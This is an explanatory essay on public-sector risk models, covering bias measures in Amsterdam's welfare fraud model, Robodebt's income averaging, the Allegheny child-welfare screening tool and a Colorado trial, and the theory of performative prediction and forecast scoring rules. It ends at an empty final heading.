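Before letting the model affect anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts review the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports analyzed the city's results and found that whether the first model looked biased, and against whom, depended on how bias was measured.

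| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the others suggest the opposite. The city chose to equalize the figures in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

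Unless a model never flags anyone wrongly, it can't make both the third and fourth rows the same for Dutch applicants and the others. The third row equals the fourth multiplied by the share of applicants with nothing wrong, which works out at 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. Those shares are based on investigators' judgments, which may have been biased.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, so that some records counted more than others. Among past applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between the label and the inputs that hinted at nationality.

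Before reweighting, people with non-Western nationalities in the test applications were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. Afterwards, the shares wrongly flagged were nearly the same. But the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew, and so did the gap in the second row of the table.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was about the same as when caseworkers screened applications.

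The excess of investigations probably arose because the model learned from data in which half of the cases were suspicious, so it gave high scores to too many people in a population where far fewer were. The city could have raised the cutoff to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since three months of applications is not much data once split by nationality and sex, but the applicants or the investigators' standards may also have changed.

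During the three-month pilot, the model replaced caseworkers entirely, so the city could not compare the model's decisions with theirs. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether they made the same errors as the model on the same kind of applicants.

Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023, and the model remains out of use. Lighthouse attributes this to the pilot's results. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot went well on the chosen measures, but the city council stopped it because councillors shared the Participatieraad's concerns. Both accounts may be partly true, since the pilot could have done well on those measures and badly on others.

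### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated debts by arithmetic on tax records, without machine learning. It did more financial damage than Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's models could have, because those models produced lists of people to check, not debts.

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The government had long compared welfare and tax records. When they didn't match, staff reviewed the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year, and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the government used software to ask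 people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software divided their earnings evenly over the fortnights, and the government charged them for any benefit that the average seemed to rule out.

A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then gets no shifts from January to June and claims a benefit. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The worker correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. The employer reports A$26,000 for the tax year, which runs from July to June.

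| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$975 |

The worker received A$6,500 and was entitled to all of it. The software calculates a debt of A$5,525, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,077.50. Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to concede, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for half of the tax year and then claimed a student payment.

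Averaging can also miss real debts. If someone on the full benefit earns A$300 every other fortnight and hides it, they are overpaid A$75 in each of those fortnights. Their earnings average A$150 a fortnight, which is within the limit, so the software would find no debt.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which welfare recipients rarely have. Peter Whiteford analyzed official data for the Royal Commission and summarized the results in an article on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on unemployment and adult student payments and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than A$200.

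The government relied on people to correct the errors, but made this hard. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised keeping payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. A mismatch had been a sensible reason to check someone's file, but the government now treated a mismatch followed by silence as proof of a debt, even though silence was weak evidence of anything.

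### What the Royal Commission found

The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The social services department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts because an average could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging until November 2019, when it stopped after the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

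The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. People reported going without food, and some took their own lives.

Compensation is still under way. Group members received about A$112 million in 2022 under a first class action settlement. SBS notes that this settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

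In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

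The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear way to seek review, and a body to audit such systems. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation.

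### The case for scoring, and for random audits

Agencies have reasons to want a score. Before the Dutch scandal, a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Most errors are more innocent, but they still grow, and Rotterdam argued that the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the repayment. It also argued that a good score spares people whose claims are probably correct from investigation. By the city's own accuracy figure, it could find 210 errors with about 667 investigations using the score, compared with 1,000 using random selection.

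Choosing whom to investigate without a model also has faults. At Rotterdam's error rate, random selection would send 79 of every 100 investigators' letters to people who had done nothing wrong. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. When a city removes a model, people make the decision again, and their biases are harder to measure.

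This argument is reasonable if the score is good, but an agency can't tell how good its score is by checking only the people the score selects. It also needs to check some people at random. A random sample shows how common errors are, which groups make them, and how many the model misses among people it rates as low risk. Child protection agencies need similar evidence about families they decide not to investigate.

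Random audits don't have to treat everyone alike. An agency can check some people more often, as long as it knows each person's chance of a check and that chance is never zero. It then divides each error it finds by the chance of having checked that person:

estimated errors = Σ (error found / chance of a check)

In the earlier example, this correctly gives 600/0.3 = 2,000 errors in group A and 200/0.1 = 2,000 in group B. The method fails for investigations that begin with a tip, because nobody knows how likely the tip was.

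The samples need to be fairly large. With 1,000 random checks and an error rate of 21%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 7% of recipients, such as those under 27 in Rotterdam, the same audit would include only about 70 people, and the margin would be nearly 10 points. A city could narrow that margin by checking more young people, but this would bother more of them.

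Random selection also does not correct for investigators who judge the same facts differently for different people. A second official could detect this by assessing some files without knowing the applicant's background or the first official's verdict. An audit that records only whether there was an error omits how much money was involved. Rotterdam's label did not distinguish a large fraud from an innocent mistake, and the Royal Commission could not establish how many Robodebt recoveries were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

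A small audit would have been enough to check Robodebt's calculations. Officials could have drawn a few hundred averaged debts at random, obtained the payslips from employers and recalculated what each person owed. Instead, the government launched the online system nationwide in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week.

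## Screening calls about child abuse in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies also have to choose whom to investigate. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, staff who screen calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. Critics have good reason to object to using that outcome, but a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado found signs that children did better when workers could see the tool's score.

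### Who sees the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. The tool covers the other four fifths of reports, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. Staff can choose whether to investigate these, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

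The software gives each child on a report a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if that score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the call screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score.

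### Foster care as a proxy for harm

The tool's first version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care or another placement outside the home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again after screeners had dismissed a first report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for dropping the second model. High scores could reflect custody disputes, in which people kept calling about the same issue. New reports were also more racially skewed than any later stage of the process, and predicting them did not further help to identify children with injuries.

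The second version predicted only court-ordered removal from home. It used 126 inputs and had an AUC of 0.76, slightly lower for Black children (0.74) than for others (0.77).

Removal is a better proxy for harm than a phone call, but it is still imperfect. An abused child whom nobody reports stays at home, and a judge may remove one child and leave another who is in equal danger. The county Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the department's 2024 account still gave the predicted outcome as removal.

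The agency also influences who is removed. A child will rarely enter foster care unless someone investigates first, so roughly

P(placement) = P(investigation) × P(placement | investigation).

Suppose 1,000 high-scoring children and 1,000 low-scoring children are in equal danger, and 10% of investigations end in foster care. If screeners use the scores to decide whom to investigate, and investigate 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, 70 high-scoring children and 30 low-scoring ones will enter foster care. The high-scoring children will seem to have been at more than twice the risk, which makes the score a self-fulfilling prediction.

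Some features of the tool limit this problem. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't directly sway their view of a family. The second version's training data ended just before the tool launched, so a loop could affect only later tests and updates. The developers also trained the model only on children whom the agency had investigated, and in the example, both groups of investigated children have the same 10% placement rate. But a placement within the two years can follow a later report, which gets its own score. Training only on investigated children also creates selective labels, because it leaves out 36,410 records of children whom the agency had not investigated.

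A randomized trial in Northampton County shows that a risk score can change foster care placements. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, with little change for the rest. The score would then look more accurate than before to anyone who judged it by placements. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The extra placements may have protected children, but reports may also have fallen because people have less reason to report parents whose child has left home.

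### A check against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues accepted that the tool might be predicting how the system responds to families, not whether children are harmed, so they compared its scores with records from the hospital that most children in the county use. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk referral divided by the odds after other referrals. Child abuse doesn't cause cancer, so the ratio for cancer should be close to 1.

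| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High scores were linked to more injuries in both groups, though less strongly among Black children. The developers found no strong link with cancer and concluded that the tool identified only abuse-related injuries. That conclusion is doubtful for children who aren't Black, because cancer was linked to their scores about as strongly as abusive injury was (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). Perhaps high-scoring families were more likely to use this hospital for any reason, which would also explain some of the link with injuries.

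### Why poor families are more visible

The tool draws on the county's data warehouse, which covered 29 areas of social services when the Associated Press (2017) described it. The second version used records of child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health care and births. A parent treated for depression through the county leaves a record there, but one who pays a private therapist may not, so the model can count the illness against only the first parent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) raises the related concern that relying on the tool could disadvantage people who have asked the government for help.

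The first version of the screening tool also used records of public benefits, such as food stamps. The developers removed these records because the data had changed over time, and made no argument about fairness. They kept an input for whether a person had ever received behavioral health services through the county.

Poverty can also lead to a report in the first place. The neglect cases the tool covers range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. A family with more money could fix many of these problems before anyone called.

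Choosing a better label would not solve this. New York City's child protection agency has a tool trained on cases in which a child was severely harmed, which is closer to what matters than foster care. But Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that its inputs include a family's neighborhood, how it manages money, and past investigations that found no abuse or neglect. A family the agency has cleared can therefore look riskier the next time someone calls.

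### How screeners use and override the score

Before the county adopted the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed 27% of the highest-risk ones, according to an older Allegheny County Department of Human Services page. If "risk" means the model's estimate, these figures show that staff decisions differed from the model's estimates, but not which were more accurate.

Staff did not always follow the tool. During its first year, a glitch caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens. Screeners also had the details of the call and could look up a family's history, so they could notice when a score made no sense. According to the county's 2024 review, supervisors in an early study overrode about a quarter of the investigations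 that the tool was supposed to make mandatory.

The same review describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), who found that screeners formed an explanation of a family's problems and used it to decide whether to trust the score. The model lacks this causal information. But the screeners knew little about how the tool worked, and some felt pressure to follow it. They reran it with slightly different data to see what changed, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes as a collaborative "game".

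*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

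### Effects on racial gaps

Studies agree fairly well that if the tool had made the decisions alone, it would have produced larger racial gaps than the workers' own decisions did (for example, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*).

Whether gaps shrank after the county introduced the tool is less certain. According to the county's review, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) compared trends in reports the tool covered with trends in reports it didn't. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The gap in removals after investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. A later version of De-Arteaga's study found no effect on disparities, according to an abstract on The Talking Machines. That study covered the tool's early days, so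 later changes to the model and the county's rules could explain the difference.

An evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers also found that gaps had narrowed, including by 32% for investigations. It compared about 31,000 children before the tool with about 20,000 afterwards, and much else changed between the two periods. The share of investigations that led the county to open a case fell by 20% among reports that the tool covered, but it also fell by 18% among abuse reports, which the tool didn't cover. The later period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

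A smaller gap doesn't show that children are safer. An agency could close it by investigating more White families without good reason, or by missing more Black children in danger.

### The Colorado experiment

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured children's injuries directly in a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The tool they tested came from the same research group as Allegheny's and also predicted foster care within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance of entering foster care below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance.

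Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigated about 30% of them. The team could look up the score only for households randomly assigned to the intervention group. Children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

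The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. These records don't depend on the agency's decisions the way foster care placements do.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with access to the score | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
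| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer hospital visit for every 29 children. All six measures improved, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

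An index combining the six measures of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (P = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them, and one alternative gave a P-value of 0.10. The share of children in the worst 1% of the whole sample for harm fell by 60% (P = 0.004), but the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance either.

The results have also changed between drafts. An earlier abstract of *Better Together?* reported a 29% fall in injuries among the same number of children. Earlier versions reported a highly significant reduction in harm disparities between groups of children, but a software error had caused this result. The corrected estimates still suggest that disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change.

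The clearest result on race was for investigations of children with below-median scores. Workers without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while workers with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the study included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

The evidence favors a real benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain. A second trial measuring the same outcomes would be far more useful than further analysis of this one.

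### Why access helped when workers didn't follow the score

Workers with the tool did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills argue that the workers chose better among children with similar scores. Children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this difference could be due to chance. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited, an increase of 5 percentage points from 6%.

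The score may have helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history. The Larimer tool summarized records workers could already look up, and it did not use the new allegation. When teams could see the score, they talked more about custody, siblings and what had recently changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

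The children at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most from an investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. A child with a low score and a worrying new injury could gain much more. Workers seem to have judged where a visit would make a difference, while the model predicted risk from past data.

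The explanation holds only if investigations, or the help that follows them, protect children. If they did nothing, sending investigators to children in greater danger would leave average harm unchanged. The trial gives indirect evidence that they protect children, but it randomized access to the score, not the investigations. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider a family's history.

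Researchers simulated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, the children would probably have done no better than they did when workers who could see the score made the decisions. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without the tool.

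### What this means for Allegheny

The Colorado trial answers part of the objection to using foster care as a label. A score that measures harm poorly can still help people who know what it leaves out. But the trial does not show that an agency should act on the score itself, as Allegheny's defaults encourage staff to do when scores are highest or lowest. Allegheny's second version also used the new allegation as an input, so screeners had less information that the model lacked.

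Larimer County also differs from Allegheny in that it is 92% White and richer than the national average, and its workers decide in teams. In Allegheny, 44% of the records used for the second version concerned Black children. Allegheny could learn more by randomly switching off the defaults for some households and comparing children's hospital visits, as Grimon and Mills did. It would also need to ask families how investigations affected them, since hospital records are unlikely to capture the distress of a needless investigation.

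Allegheny County still uses the tool. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). People had filed several civil rights complaints the previous fall, and the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) reported that Justice Department lawyers had encouraged formal complaints. No outcome appears to have become public by late 2026.

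## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A poor prognosis can lead doctors to end life support, which makes death more likely. A high readmission score can prompt follow-up care that keeps a patient out of hospital. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call the prognosis self-fulfilling and the readmission score self-negating. Both are performative predictions. The theory of such predictions examines what happens when an agency retrains a model on data the model has influenced, and whether any forecast can then be correct.

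### Data that depend on the model

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a distribution, D, that stays the same whatever a model predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces D with D(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that determine the model's predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once an agency uses that model. In Pearl's notation, this is the distribution under do(θ).

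Their opening example is a bank that charges more interest to people it expects to default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

If ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, the average loss of a model in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to test them. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

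Adding made-up numbers to the paper's coin-flip example shows the difference, though the default rates here are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. Half of a lender's applicants have shaky finances and half have sound ones. If everyone paid the same interest, 62% of the shaky group and 38% of the sound group would default. But the lender sets interest by predicted risk, and the interest affects actual risk. An applicant's actual risk rises by one percentage point for every four points of predicted risk above 50%, and falls by one point for every four points below.

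The lender's first model predicts that 62% of the shaky group will default. Once the lender uses it, 65% default. A retrained model predicts 65%, and 65.75% default. The next predicts 65.75%, and 65.94% default. Retraining settles at 66%, where prediction and outcome agree, so that model is stable, but it doesn't have the lowest loss.

| Predicted risk for the shaky group | Share who default | Average squared error |
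|---|---|---|
| 50% (same score for everyone) | 62% | 0.250 |
| 66% (stable model) | 66% | 0.224 |
| 74% (optimal model) | 68% | 0.221 |

The optimal model, meaning only the one with the lowest possible squared error, predicts default rates that are six points too high. Its predictions push the actual rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

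Neither model is necessarily good for anyone. The first row has the largest error, yet people with shaky finances do best there, while people with sound finances do worst. The total number of defaults is the same in all three rows. Choosing between these results requires a judgment about who should bear the risk, and minimizing the loss doesn't provide one.

An optimal model is also hard to recognize. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produces, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data it produces. The lender would have to try out exaggerated scores on real applicants, or know in advance how they would respond.

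### When retraining settles down

In the loan example, the distance from the stable prediction falls from 4 points to 1 and then to 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this whenever

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the model. A weak response also keeps the stable and optimal models close together, because the distance between them is at most proportional to ε.

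When people respond strongly to a forecast, retraining the model may never produce a stable forecast. Suppose an event never happens if the forecast is 50% or higher and always happens if it is lower. If a model predicts 100%, the event never happens, so the next model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 0%. The event then happens every time, and the model after that predicts 100% again.

The theory also assumes that the same model would produce the same data whenever someone used it. This assumption fails when earlier data affect later data, as accumulated crime records do in the urn model of police patrols. It also fails when the population changes independently of the model, which is the main reason hospitals update their risk scores.

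### Updating a score that doctors have used

Updating a medical score can make it worse, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show. Suppose a hospital fits its first score, ρ₀, to records from before doctors had any score. It estimates P(Y | X), the risk of outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. Doctors then use ρ₀, and the hospital later fits a new score, ρ₁, to the latest records. The new score estimates

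P(Y | X, do(ρ₀)),

which is the risk to patients whose doctors have already seen the old score and acted on it. The hospital now takes away the old score and shows doctors the new one. Patients who were safe because of the old warning no longer get it.

Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. High estimates of flu risk lead to widespread vaccination, so fewer people get flu. Someone who then estimates the risk again, without considering why it fell, may conclude that nobody needs the vaccine. Similarly, if doctors stop prescribing a drug to patients whom a score flags as in danger from it, those patients do better, and an updated score will underestimate the danger. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records arose in much the same way, except that the doctors were acting on their own knowledge rather than on a score.

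Repeatedly updating a risk score can make it swing back and forth. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat more intensively as the score rises, lowering the risk from 50% by two points for every three points on the score. The first score is 50%, so treatment cuts the patient's actual risk to 17%. The updated score is therefore 17%, and doctors treat so lightly that the risk rises to 39%. Later scores are 39%, 24% and 34%, and they gradually settle at 30%.

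That score is stable and correctly predicts what happens, but it leads to milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk of 50% would justify. Retraining won't reveal this problem, because the forecast keeps coming true.

If doctors instead fully treat everyone with a score above 30% and nobody else, the score alternates between 50% and 10% forever, so patients like this one get treatment under every other version of the score. Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur when higher scores lead to more intervention, depending on how strongly risk responds to the score. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once interventions have altered the data, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. The AUC can also mislead, because it can rise when a model harms patients and fall when it helps them.

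Updating in this way is harmless if nobody acts on the score. If people do act on it, analysts could in principle model the effect of every intervention, but they would need to know what doctors did because of the score, and medical records rarely show that.

### A separate forecast for each action

Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between those who see the influence of forecasts as a possible force for good and those who want forecasters to anticipate people's reactions and correct for them. The philosopher Khosrowi, whose work they summarize, finds both positions unsatisfactory. Using the influence lets values shape a forecast and may make it less credible, while correcting for it may give up benefits. A forecaster can avoid part of this dilemma by predicting what will happen under each available action and leaving the choice to someone else.

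*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 to illustrate how a forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose the government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Suppose also that the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it.

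| Forecast chance of a large outbreak | Government's response | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Distancing | 0% |
| 50% or lower | No distancing | 100% |

If the government orders distancing only when an outbreak seems likely, no single probability can be an accurate forecast. After a forecast of 90%, the government orders distancing and prevents the outbreak. After a forecast of 10%, it does nothing and the outbreak happens. But the forecaster can publish two probabilities, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. If the government then orders distancing and few people fall ill, the forecast was correct. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

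The problem with the single number comes from the government's all-or-nothing response. If the government responded gradually, so that the chance of an outbreak was always 100% minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct. But it would be much less useful than the two conditional forecasts, because the government couldn't learn from it what distancing achieves.

Conditioning works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. With F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome, the requirement is

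P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

In other words, once we know what the government did, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which variables can influence which, this separation is the only guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists, though one may still exist by luck without it.

The separation can fail in several ways. A frightening forecast may keep people at home even if the government does nothing, so fewer will fall ill than the "no distancing" forecast implied. The forecaster could also condition the forecast on people's voluntary behavior, but the government doesn't control that. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty with loans. Predicting default at each interest rate accounts for the rate's effect, but applicants may also change their payment habits to get a better score, which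 weakens the patterns the model learned.

Confounding between the action and the outcome causes a different failure. For example, conditional forecasts based directly on the home-visit records would lead the health service to cancel visits that work. A conditional forecast can guide a choice only if it estimates P(Y | do(A)) rather than P(Y | A).

Nobody can check a forecast of what an action would lead to unless someone takes that action. For example, a government that acts to contain a predicted epidemic never finds out whether the outbreak would have been large if it had done nothing. This makes it hard to reward forecasters for telling the truth.

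### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. One of the best known is the Brier score,

−(f − y)²,

where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. But the proof assumes that the forecast can't influence the event.

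Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a forecaster scores better by lying. In medical terms, suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, the hospital chooses the better treatment, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% and 25%, the hospital chooses the worse treatment, and half as many patients are treated successfully. The expected score nevertheless rises to −0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The false figure of 20% doesn't lower the score, since nobody receives that treatment.

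Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general ensure honest forecasts when people's responses can change the outcome. Unless a rule gives the same score whatever happens, people could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false report score higher than a true one. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take.

The hospital can do better if it knows more about the decision. It could pay the forecaster one unit for each successful treatment, which removes any reason to steer it toward the worse option. But the forecaster could then report 90% for the better treatment instead of 50% and earn the same amount, because the hospital would make the same choice. A small bonus for accuracy gives the forecaster a reason to report 50%. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 × [1 − (f − y)²], where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the treatment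 succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest forecaster then expects 0.65 per patient, while one who steers the hospital toward the worse treatment expects 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap between the treatments' success rates, here 0.25, or the forecaster might again earn more by steering, so the hospital needs some idea of that gap in advance.

Another approach is to stop penalizing forecasters for unpredictability. If p is the true probability, the expected squared error is

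(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the rest is chance. If n patients receive a treatment and a share p̂ of them recover, the hospital can estimate the mistake alone as

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

A forecaster judged on this gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a predictable treatment. But this measure does not penalize the dishonest forecaster in the example, because the forecast for the treatment that patients received was exactly right.

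The hospital can test every forecast only if it uses every treatment at least occasionally. It could choose treatments partly by lottery and divide each forecast's score by the probability of choosing that treatment, just as a welfare agency can weight the results of random audits. Forecasters would then get their best average score by reporting what they believe, but the hospital would knowingly give some patients the treatment that looks worse.

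### Withholding scores at random

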